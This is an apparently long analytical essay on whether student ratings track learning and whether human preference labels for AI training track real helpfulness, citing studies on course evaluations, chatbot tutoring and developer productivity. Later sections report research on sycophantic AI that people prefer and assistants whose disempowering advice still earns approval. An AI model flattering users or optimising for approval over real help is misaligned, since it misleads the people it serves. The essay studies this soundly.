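A teacher can raise scores on a shared exam by drilling students on the likely questions. Students' performance in the next course is a better sign of what they learned, and two groups of economists have measured it at institutions that randomly assigned students to teachers.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The registrar spread women and recruited athletes evenly across sections and otherwise placed students at random, so students could not choose their calculus teacher. Every section had the same syllabus and took the same exams at the same time. Professors split the grading by question, with one marking question 1 for every student and another marking question 2, so they could not grade their own classes more generously. All students then had to take more mathematics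 and engineering, even if they had disliked calculus.

Carrell and West estimated each professor's value added, meaning how much better or worse their students did than expected, first in introductory calculus and then in the later courses that required it. A professor one standard deviation above average on either measure raised students' results in those courses by about .05 standard deviations. But the professors who raised calculus results were not generally the same ones who raised later results.

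Students tended to prefer professors who improved their results in the current course. When Carrell and West ranked professors by how effective students thought they were, the ranking correlated .36 with value added in calculus and −.31 with value added in later courses. All six rating questions they reported had this pattern of a positive correlation for calculus and a negative one for later courses, including a question about how much students had learned. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for calculus results.

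Students of more experienced professors tended to do worse in calculus but better afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may stick closely to the material on the exam, which all the professors could see in advance, while experienced ones teach more broadly. They also mention that students who got a disappointing grade in calculus may have worked harder later to make up for it.

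The conflict between immediate and later results is less certain than the rankings suggest. Carrell and West's two rankings of value added correlate at −.68, but their model directly estimates the covariance between the two effects at −.0004, which is not significantly different from zero. Dividing by the standard deviations gives a correlation of about −.15. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered more subjects, Carrell and West describe the ratings only as poor predictors of later achievement, not as predictors of worse achievement.

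In *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011) found a similar reversal at Bocconi University in Milan. They followed students who entered in 1998 to study management, economics, or law with management. A computer program assigned students to classes separately for each compulsory course. Teachers of the same course covered the same material and set the same exam. The economists judged each teacher by the grades their students later got in other compulsory courses.

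The best and worst teachers of a course differed on average by .23 standard deviations in their students' later grades, or about 3 percent of the average grade. This gap was worth an estimated 14 euros a month in starting salary. Yet a teacher one standard deviation more effective than average received ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move someone from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the course's own exam got ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Braga and colleagues reported the same negative relationship between effectiveness and ratings in the version they published in 2014.

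Braga and colleagues explain this with a model in which good teaching demands effort and students give teachers lower ratings for it, especially students who find the work hardest. Two of their other findings fit this model. Ratings matched teachers' effectiveness more closely in classes with more high-scoring students, and students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests that they were partly reporting how they felt. The next section covers the separate question of whether students can tell that demanding teaching has helped them.

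A poor teacher might also frighten students into working harder later, which would make that teacher look effective. Braga and colleagues checked for this by controlling for students' earlier grades, and their estimates of effectiveness changed little. The study covers only one intake at one selective university, whose students may respond differently to hard courses than students elsewhere.

*Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) conflicts with some of these findings. It also studied university students randomly assigned to instructors, across a wide variety of subjects. Instructors who raised scores on a common final exam, graded by committee, also raised their students' performance in the next course. So teaching that raises exam scores doesn't necessarily harm later learning. This result is easier to reconcile with the Air Force data if the true correlation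 there is near −.15 or zero than if it is −.68.

### How high could the correlation be?

The Air Force figures also help the defenders of ratings in one respect. Teachers in a standardized course may differ so little in their effect on exam scores that even perfect ratings would produce a low correlation in a multisection study. Carrell and West estimate that calculus professors account for a variance of .0028 in students' scores. Peculiarities of each section, such as an unusually lively group, account for .0255, and differences among students that the model can't explain account for .7012. With twenty students in a section, the highest correlation that perfect ratings of the professors could reach is roughly

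$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0028}{0.0028 + 0.0255 + 0.7012/20}} \approx .21$$

A correlation of .12 would look respectable against a ceiling of .21, but that ceiling is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the professors' variance is consistent with ceilings from about .04 to .69, and the ceiling is probably higher in courses with less standardized teaching. The correlation between ratings and learning could also exceed the ceiling if students noticed whatever had made their particular section go well.

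This supports the students' judgment more than it supports using ratings to choose professors. If ratings correlate .36 with professors' effects on calculus results, and a one standard deviation increase in professor quality raises student achievement by .05 standard deviations, then choosing a professor rated one standard deviation higher raises achievement by about .02 standard deviations. In later courses, the same choice may have no effect on achievement or lower it slightly.

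Some institutions have stopped relying on ratings for promotion or tenure decisions. In 2018 an arbitrator ordered Ryerson University in Canada to ensure that student ratings "are not used to measure teaching effectiveness" in those decisions. Uttl and colleagues cite the ruling in the 2019 analysis. Using ratings as private feedback for the teacher is much less controversial.

### Grading for better ratings

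Once ratings affect careers, teachers have a reason to raise their ratings directly, for example by giving easier grades. Krautmann and Sander (1999) found that teachers who gave higher grades received better ratings, after allowing for how much their students had learned. Braga and colleagues note that several other studies agree, and that researchers regard this as a key cause of grade inflation.

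Lenient grading can't fully explain the usual link between higher grades and higher ratings. Air Force Academy professors had no control over their own students' calculus grades, but those whose students scored well still got higher ratings. Some of the link must therefore come from students who did better on the exam. At Bocconi, teachers marked their own students' papers, subject to a coordinator's check, but students rated them before taking the exam. Leniency there could have raised a teacher's ratings only through a reputation for it or through hints about the exam.

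The evidence that teachers change their grading in response is weaker. In a 2020 review quoted in *Course evaluations are garbage science*, Stroebe argues that insecure staff, such as young academics without tenure, are particularly motivated to raise their ratings by grading leniently. Devlin similarly argues in *Student Teaching Evaluations are Effective, but Not in the Way You Think*, drawing on twelve years as a department chair and dean, that ratings encourage younger instructors to "teach to the evaluation". These are informed opinions about motives, and they don't establish how many teachers lower their standards or by how much.

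Abrami and d'Apollonia also argued that standards can be too high as well as too low, and that ratings help identify teachers who find the right balance. Uttl and colleagues reply that this would let students set the standard, which might fall short of what the next course or a job requires. The Bocconi results support this reply, since students there gave lower ratings to the teachers who prepared them best for later courses.

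Lenient grading could also spread without any teacher deciding to grade more leniently. If easier grades raise ratings, a department that renews the contracts of only its highest-rated lecturers will gradually end up with more lenient graders.

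## Why people misjudge what has helped them

Air Force Academy cadets said they had learned a lot from professors whose students tended to do worse later. The cadets had no reason to lie, but people can't directly observe how much they have learned. They infer it from what they noticed during the course, such as how clear the explanations seemed or how often they got stuck.

### Enjoyment, the feeling of learning, and learning

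A rating can mix enjoyment of the experience, the feeling of learning (a person's own sense of how much they gained), and learning itself, which is what they can show on a test or in a demonstration. For example, someone who watches a cheerful chef make hollandaise may enjoy it and feel sure they could make the sauce, but curdle it when they try at home.

*Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop. In one, students took part in a computer experiment and analyzed their own class's data. In the other, they only heard about the experiment and analyzed ready-made data. Students in the hands-on version knew more afterwards and felt more confident, but they did not rate the workshop more highly. Only 39 students filled in the questionnaire, too few to rule out a modest difference in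 the ratings.

In that workshop, learning correlated with the feeling of learning but not with enjoyment. Across many studies, though, the feeling of learning is closer to enjoyment. The 2010 meta-analysis by Sitzmann and colleagues found that people's impressions of their own learning correlated most strongly with motivation and satisfaction, and only moderately with what they had actually learned. It covered 166 studies and 41,237 learners, three quarters of them university students and most of the rest employees. Even when learners had practiced assessing themselves and received feedback on their accuracy, their impressions correlated less with learning than with motivation. Some of this difference may again come from people answering all the questions in one sitting.

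In a commentary on the meta-analysis, the management scholars Steven Armstrong and Cynthia Fukami went further, suggesting that if learning is painful, people who learned more may report having learned less. A moderate positive correlation across so many studies is evidence against this as a general rule, but experiments have shown some of the ways it can still happen in particular classes.

### Ease mistaken for mastery

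Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, showed 120 undergraduates 72 paintings, six by each of 12 artists. Each painting appeared for three seconds with the artist's name below it. For half of the artists, all six paintings came in a row (blocked practice). The other six artists' paintings were mixed together. The students then tried to name the painter of each of a set of new paintings by the same 12 artists, and the computer gave them the right answer after each mistake.

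In the first round of the test, students correctly named 61 percent of the artists they had studied in mixed order and 35 percent of those they had studied in blocks. Guessing would have produced about 8 percent. After the whole test, the researchers asked which method had helped more. Although 78 percent of the students had done better with mixed practice, 78 percent said blocked practice was as good or better. At least 56 percent therefore did better with mixed practice without recognizing it.

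The mistake is understandable, since Kornell and Bjork had also expected blocked practice to work better. Seeing six paintings in a row by one artist makes the style look obvious, and students seem to have taken that ease as a sign that they would recognize it later. They might have learned otherwise from the test, but only if they knew which artists they had studied in which way. When the researchers asked 28 of them, they correctly recalled the method for 74 percent of the mixed artists but only 55 percent of the blocked ones, which is close to chance. So a student could see that an answer was wrong without being able to tell which method they had used to study that artist.

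In a second experiment, 80 students only had to say whether a new painting was by one of the artists they had studied. They recognized 77 percent of the paintings by artists from the mixed condition and 67 percent of those by artists from the blocked condition. Of the 72 students who thought one method had worked better, 64 chose blocked practice.

Bjork calls a condition like mixed practice a "desirable difficulty", because it makes studying harder but improves long-term memory. But not every difficulty helps, so learners can't correct their judgment by assuming that whatever feels harder is working. Carvalho and Goldstone (2014), in *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning*, explain that mixing helps people learn categories that look alike, because it draws attention to the differences between them, while blocked study draws attention to what members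 of one category share. Kornell and Bjork also cite evidence that blocked practice can be better for complex movements.

A smooth lecture can mislead people in the same way. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who watched the awkward lecturer expected to remember less but remembered just as much.

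### Effort mistaken for failure

Deslauriers and colleagues ran an experiment with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split each course into two groups for two consecutive classes near the end of term. In the first class, one group had a lecture on static equilibrium while the other learned the same topic actively. The groups swapped methods for the second class, on fluids.

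The researchers kept almost everything else the same, including the handouts and the solutions shown for the sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried the problem in small groups. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test, written by a researcher who had not seen the course materials.

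Students in the active class scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than students in the lecture but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class scored better than about 68 percent of the lecture students but gave a lower rating of their own learning than about 71 percent of them.

The researchers then interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Being stuck on a problem is unpleasant, and it makes people aware of what they don't understand. A student who watches someone else solve the problem may not understand it either, but is less likely to find out.

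The survey answers fit this explanation. Students who considered the instructor effective felt they had learned about half a standard deviation more. In interviews, students mostly took "effective" to mean clear, organized and smooth. Once the researchers controlled for students' views of the instructor, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. But both answers came from the same form, so students who felt they had learned a lot may have credited the instructor for it.

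The Harvard study covered two classes at one selective university, with tests on the same day, and other studies have had mixed results. In a survey of university courses reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. That agrees with the Harvard result, though the courses may have differed in other ways. But in a randomized crossover trial reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, on both days and on all four questions.

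The medical researchers suggest that their students, who already had a degree and a year of medical school, may have been better at judging their own learning. Deslauriers and colleagues have some evidence for this, because students who knew more physics beforehand had a sense of their own learning that matched their test scores more closely. But in the medical trial, students with stronger academic records did not respond differently from the rest. The subject matter, or the way the sessions were run, could explain the difference between the two studies just as well.

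An explanation may also make students less wary of effort. In a later physics course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term presenting the evidence that active learning works and that feelings can mislead. By the end of term, over 65 percent of students said they had come to see active learning as more effective. There was no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds without the presentation.

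### The missing comparison and the delayed result

To know whether a course helped, a person has to compare what they can do now with what they could have done without it, but they only see the first. A student who took one section of calculus doesn't know how they would have done in another, and a trainee who improved during a six-month program might have improved as much from six months at work.

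I know of no experiment that isolates this cause, but a finding from the 2010 meta-analysis weakly supports it. Learners' self-assessments matched their learning more closely when they rated how much they knew than when they rated how much they had gained. Estimating a gain means remembering how little you knew before, which is hard once you know more. However, many tests measure current knowledge rather than gains, which could also explain the finding.

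The painting experiment showed that people can misjudge which method helped them more even after trying both. Showing them separate results for each method may be more useful.

Some effects of training also appear only after people have rated it. In a 1979 experiment by John Shea and Robyn Morgan, people practiced three sequences of movements 18 times each, either one sequence at a time or in mixed order. Those who practiced one sequence at a time did better during practice, which gave them good reason to think they were ahead, but they did worse on a later test with a new task.

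### When the helper is an AI

An AI assistant can lead people to make several of these errors at once, because it writes fluently, it removes effort, and people who use it for a task rarely do the same task without it.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when students practice math with a chatbot. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in the fall of 2023. After a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced in one of three ways and then took an exam without laptops, books or notes. The control group practiced with only textbooks and class notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions in its instructions. Both chatbots used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

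Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports what the students believed as well as how they scored:

| Compared with the control group | Practice problems | Exam without AI | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much as other students |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | They had done better |

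Both groups were too optimistic. Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, and the chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on high school mathematics, which would remove one source of harm. But more accurate answers would also make copying more tempting, and a student who copies a correct solution still misses the practice.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the right answers, so the experiment can't show how much each difference protected students. It also measured only how well they did at the end of the same session.

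Easy help doesn't always feel good. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a study in which students learning chess could ask an AI to reveal a move whenever they wanted. Their learning suffered, and many said the experience became less enjoyable, so enjoyment ratings might have helped detect the problem in that case.

Professionals can misjudge AI help as well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers working on large software projects that they knew well. Becker and colleagues work at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which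 were among the best models of early 2025. The researchers measured the effect as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Beforehand, the developers expected an $S$ of −24 percent, and after the study they estimated −20 percent. The measured figure was +19 percent. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they believed they had finished in 80 minutes when the average was 119. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from +2 to +39 percent, so the slowdown itself may have been small, but the developers' estimate is well outside it.

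The developers had recorded their own times for each task, and those records contradicted their overall impression. They did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Their estimate after months of work was only four points from their forecast, which suggests that they were still relying largely on what they had expected.

The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools developers use now. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, as more developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole tasks. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

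METR calls these data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup and thinks the true figure is probably higher. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record. METR thinks developers probably were working faster with AI by early 2026, but warns that developers' own reports of very large speedups can be unreliable.

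A developer could also be right about their own speed and miss problems that fall on someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individuals were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. These figures can't prove that AI was responsible, but they show why a survey of how productive developers feel is a poor way to judge a whole team.

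Language learners in one study distinguished between what they liked and what they thought taught them. In *AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Korean adults practiced spoken English with a system built on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. One version gave written feedback listing their mistakes. The other two repeated what they had said in better English, using either a neutral voice or a clone of the learner's own. Learners enjoyed these two versions more, and one said the list of mistakes had "really hurt my feelings."

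Nine learners said the written corrections best supported learning, and nine said their own cloned voice did. But when asked which version they would actually use, ten chose the cloned voice and only six chose the corrections. At least three people therefore thought the corrections were best for learning but would have used something else. The researchers did not test what anyone learned, so nobody knows which group was right. Still, training the system on what learners would use would produce a different product from training it on what they thought helped them learn.

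### When people judge accurately

People judge their own abilities with some accuracy. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .32 between how well people thought they did on a task and how well they did. *How Smart Do You Think You Are*, another meta-analysis, found a correlation of .33 between people's estimates of their intelligence and their test results. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* found a higher correlation, .47 across 67 studies, for language skills. By the pairwise formula used earlier, of two people, the one who rates their language skills higher would also do better on the test about 65 percent of the time.

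People may judge their ability to speak a language relatively well because they constantly see whether others understand them. The meta-analysis doesn't test this explanation, but it did find that accuracy depends on the criteria people are given and on whether they have had training in assessing themselves. People also estimated their intelligence more accurately when researchers told them exactly whom to compare themselves with.

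People may also judge themselves more accurately when the question is narrow, such as whether they can read a particular X-ray rather than whether they are a good doctor. In research on the health professions that Ward summarizes, correlations between self-assessments and measured performance ranged from .02 to .65 for factual knowledge, while no study of overall performance over a long period found one above .32.

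All of these figures concern how good people are at something. Working out what made them good is harder. A woman may know that she speaks excellent Spanish and still credit her evening class, when she learned most of it from her mother-in-law.

Feedback helps most with this second question when it arrives quickly, shows the outcome the person cares about, and has an obvious cause. If someone asks a chatbot how to clear a paper jam, follows the instructions and sees the page come out, they have good reason to think the advice worked. The students with GPT Base also got quick feedback when they finished a worksheet, but that was a poor measure of what they had learned. The students in the painting experiment had feedback on the right outcome but couldn't trace it to a method. Someone choosing between two ways of studying could avoid both problems by using each for half of the material, testing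 themselves a week later, and scoring each half separately.

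## Whether the finding carries over to preference labels

People who judge AI responses could make many of the same mistakes as trainees and students. The argument for caution about their approval has four premises:

1. A preference label is a reaction, which people give before they know the consequences.
2. Reactions of this kind track outcomes weakly.
3. Training selects strongly for responses that earn good labels.
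4. Strong selection on a weak proxy need not improve the outcome.

Approval alone therefore does not show that a trained model helps people. A popular assistant may help people a great deal, just as a popular course may teach well, but someone has to measure the help separately.

Premises 3 and 4 are about the training process, which is the subject of the next section. Premises 1 and 2 are about the people who give the labels, and how well these premises hold depends on the request.

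### A joke, a proof and a divorce

Someone who asks an assistant for a joke wants a laugh. If they laugh, the response has worked, whatever happens later. Liking is the outcome here, so premise 2 is false. This applies only when the joke is for the person giving the label. A best man may like a joke that the wedding guests don't find funny, and a paid rater may not share the user's sense of humor.

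Readers can find a proof convincing and overlook a gap in it, so their approval is a weak guide to whether it is correct. But nobody has to wait for the consequences to discover the gap. A careful mathematician can find it by reading the proof, and software can check the proof if someone writes it in a formal language. Companies therefore don't need to rely on approval to judge proofs.

A student who wants to learn to write proofs needs more than a correct proof. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help improved people's results in a game while they had it, but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Players who did better with help tended to do worse on their own, with a correlation of −.31 among 97 people.

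Premises 1 and 2 are most plausible for personal advice. Suppose a woman describes two years of arguments and asks an assistant whether she should divorce her husband. Whether the advice is good depends on facts she may have left out, on what her husband does next, and on how she and her children are doing in a few years. Even then, she will only know how the choice she made turned out. If she gives the answer a thumbs-up that evening, her rating mostly reflects how it made her feel.

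People may not even be trying to pick the most useful advice. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that trained a model on these choices would be rewarding it for making people feel understood.

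People also act on advice that may do little for them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed their health, career or relationships for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Afterwards, 75 percent of this group reported following its advice, but they had no significant long-term gain in well-being compared with people who had casual conversations. Well-being is a broad measure, and good advice about one job application might not affect it. Still, following advice takes more trust than clicking a button to label a preference, and in this trial it was not evidence of a lasting benefit.

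### How rating a response differs from rating a course

A trainee usually rates one course on its own, so the rating depends partly on how generously that person rates everything. Paid raters usually compare two responses, which removes this problem. Suppose rater $i$ would give response $j$ the score

$$X_{ij} = a_i + h_j + s_j + e_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the rater's general leniency, $h_j$ is how much the response would help, $s_j$ is its surface appeal, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score. When the same rater compares responses A and B, the leniency cancels:

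$$X_{iA} - X_{iB} = (h_A - h_B) + (s_A - s_B) + (e_{iA} - e_{iB})$$

Differences in leniency weaken the correlations among trainees but cancel out when one person compares two responses, so those correlations may understate how well comparisons track outcomes. Surface appeal does not cancel out, because a charming response can win a comparison just as a charming instructor can raise a course's ratings.

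Companies also tell paid raters what to look for. When they tell raters to put accuracy ahead of tone, they are asking for something closer to a utility judgment than to a report of enjoyment. A rater with enough time can also look up a doubtful claim.

Training can also help people notice things that others miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist. The friend version was more likely to endorse the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame. Raters without clinical training noticed only 60 percent of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and they found the three versions about equally helpful. The study did not test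 whether the endorsements left anyone worse off.

Other comparisons between ordinary readers and experts give mixed results. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), readers' ratings of helpfulness correlated .42 with the researchers' scores for how well each response served the person's goal. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), people rated how confident they would be in following advice for victims of abuse and how difficult the advice would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that experts considered perfect and the rest. Both studies used expert opinion as the standard, and experts could also be wrong about what would help.

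Paid raters also have no personal stake in the answer, and any flattery in it is directed at someone else, which protects them from some errors. They are also less likely to judge a response by the model's reputation, provided they don't know which model wrote it.

That reputation can matter a lot to users. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models and described it accurately, or as better or worse than it was. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description thought it was more intelligent. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the description had no effect on the quality of their work. Changes in people's opinion of the model were predicted by whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but not by how well they did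 on the tasks.

Even the delay before a response can affect how users rate it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people found responses more thoughtful when they arrived after 9 to 20 seconds than after 2 seconds.

But a paid rater also knows less than the user. The rater who reads the question about divorce can't ask the woman whether she is afraid of her husband, and will never hear what she decided.

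### Studies that measured both approval and outcomes

Some studies test premise 2 without relying on a comparison with trainees. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people math and trivia questions with AI-written, step-by-step plans for solving them. For each of 300 questions, participants saw two plans and picked the one they expected to help more. The software then gave them one of the two at random and recorded whether they got the right answer and how long it took. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into one measure of helpfulness, adjusted for each person's skill.

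An earlier study by some of the same researchers is closer to a training course. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), 45 students learned difficult English words using memory aids written by an AI model, such as one that linked "benevolent" to "benefit". The students rated some aids on a five-point scale and chose between others, and the flashcard app counted how many attempts they needed to learn each word.

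In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied AI customer service agents that handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers. A largely automatic check of the company's records and the agent's actions showed whether the agent had completed the task. Three people who did not know the result read 150 of the conversations and rated how satisfying they were. Separately, an AI judge scored conversations after seeing the customer's goal and everything the agent had done.

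All three studies can be compared by how often the response that people rated higher or chose was also the one that worked better. Chance is 50 percent.

| Study | Who or what judged | Agreement with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues, math | Users choosing a plan | 52% |
| | Six reward models | 51 to 60% |
| Balepur and colleagues, trivia | Users choosing a plan | 56% |
| | Six reward models | 51 to 53% |
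| *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* | Students choosing a memory aid | 41% |
| | Students rating memory aids | 51% |
| Bodhwani and colleagues | People rating satisfaction | 44% |
| | AI judge that saw the goal and the agent's actions | 73% |

The 41 and 44 percent are both within the range that chance could produce, so they don't show that people prefer what fails. The 41 percent comes from only 59 pairs of memory aids. The users' 52 and 56 percent correspond to correlations of about .06 and .18 by the pairwise formula used for trainees. These happen to be very close to the figures for how well trainees' liking and utility judgments predict transfer.

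Measurement error makes the users in the plan study look somewhat worse than they were. Only about seven people tried each plan, so the researchers must sometimes have labeled the wrong plan as more helpful. If users pick the better plan with probability $a$, and the researchers identify it correctly with probability $b$, the two agree with probability

$$P = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

as long as their errors are independent. Suppose the researchers were right 75 percent of the time. The users' true accuracy would then be about 54 percent in math and 61 percent in trivia, which is better but still not very good.

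The random assignment provides a check that does not depend on those labels. If users could tell which plan suited them, they should have done better when the software assigned them the one they had picked. In most comparisons, they did no better with that plan than with the one they had rejected.

Balepur and colleagues also found that users tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. In one math problem, every user preferred a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer over a correct plan with an unnecessary last step. But when users failed with the least helpful plans, the steps were usually correct and the users had carried them out badly, so a rater checking those plans for factual errors would usually have found none.

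The reward models had the same weakness as the users. They predicted which plans users preferred somewhat better than which plans helped users, agreeing with users' preferences 53 to 67 percent of the time. GPT-4o, acting as an outside judge, picked the more helpful plan 59 percent of the time in math and 56 percent in trivia. Judging plans without doing the task could give a small advantage, but with about 150 questions in each subject, the result could also be chance.

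The customer service results suggest that access to information matters a great deal. Of the conversations that the human panel found satisfying, 57.5 percent had failed the customer, almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample. Among the conversations with agents that the researchers had deliberately impaired, the panel gave its highest rating to one that broke off in the middle of the task. The AI judge did much better, and only 20 percent of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40 percent overall. However, the judge used a different rubric as well as extra information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing what the agent did.

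The clearest case of agreement comes from the same study, where Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the AI judge's scores for each of 25 agents and found that the resulting ranking correlated .94 with the ranking by tasks completed. Even an AI stand-in for the customer, which saw neither the goal nor the agent's actions, picked the worse of two closely matched agents only 30 percent of the time, though its ratings of single conversations were no better than chance. As with training courses, ratings that are poor guides to individual cases can still help someone choose between averages. This helps a company decide which model to release, but it is less useful for training on preference labels, where each label compares two responses to a single prompt.

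*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar gap among programmers. In the study, 243 people worked on short coding tasks for 35 minutes, either alone or with one of seven AI models. People working alone took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, and those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. But programmers accepted only 5 percent of the larger model's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9 percent of the smaller model's, and rated the larger model as less helpful. They complained that its suggestions didn't account for the rest of their code, and that its chat responses were slow, at about 10 seconds instead of 5.

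This is weaker evidence than the paper's summary suggests. Neither the 64 seconds nor the gap between 5 and 9 percent was statistically significant. GPT-3.5 saved programmers the most time, and they also accepted the most autocomplete suggestions from it, so the mismatch depends largely on one model. The tasks were short, and all the models are now very old. However, the suggestions programmers accepted from CodeLlama-34b were more likely to remain in their code over the next minute than those from CodeLlama-7b, so what people kept matched the time saved better than what they first accepted.

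### When experts disagree

A company could hire experts, hoping for better labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts at least agree with one another. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They used a detailed rubric with eight criteria, including empathy and the likelihood of harm, and had practiced with it together for 90 minutes.

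Their agreement was poor on every criterion. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between responses rather than between raters. It ranged from .09 to .30, and researchers usually consider anything below .40 poor. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed, and those about ADHD were the least disputed.

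In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their ratings. One first considered whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third wanted the assistant to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92 percent of the responses a 2 out of 5 for how clearly they explained the assistant's limits.

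Some of this disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists compared responses instead of scoring them, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. But the psychiatrist who looks for warmth and the one who looks for safety will sometimes choose differently, however the company words the question.

Disagreement also limits how well the ratings can predict anything. If the psychiatrists' individual differences are unrelated to the outcome, the highest correlation that one psychiatrist's ratings can have with it is the square root of their reliability:

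$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{.269} \approx .52$$

The .269 is the intraclass correlation for all eight criteria together. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the limit to about .72. But averaging is a poor solution if only one of them is right about what patients need. The study can't show whether that was the case, because it had no patients to follow up.

Agreement among raters would not have settled the question either. The three people who rated the customer service conversations agreed closely (.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), but their ratings carried almost no information about whether the customer got what they wanted. A company that only checks whether its raters agree could miss this.

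### Users' clicks and raters' labels

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks come from people who wanted the answer for themselves. Sharma and colleagues analyzed over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated this way between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs or lead them to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. Examples include an assistant confirming that a user's colleagues are spying on them, or writing every message in someone's romantic relationship. In a separate sample, fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind.

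The pattern changed where the transcript showed that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the assistant drafted, then come back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition." Ratings in this group were well below average, which is not surprising because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Still, the low ratings show that premise 1 doesn't hold for every click. People sometimes rate a conversation after they have seen what came of it, so their rating can reflect the result.

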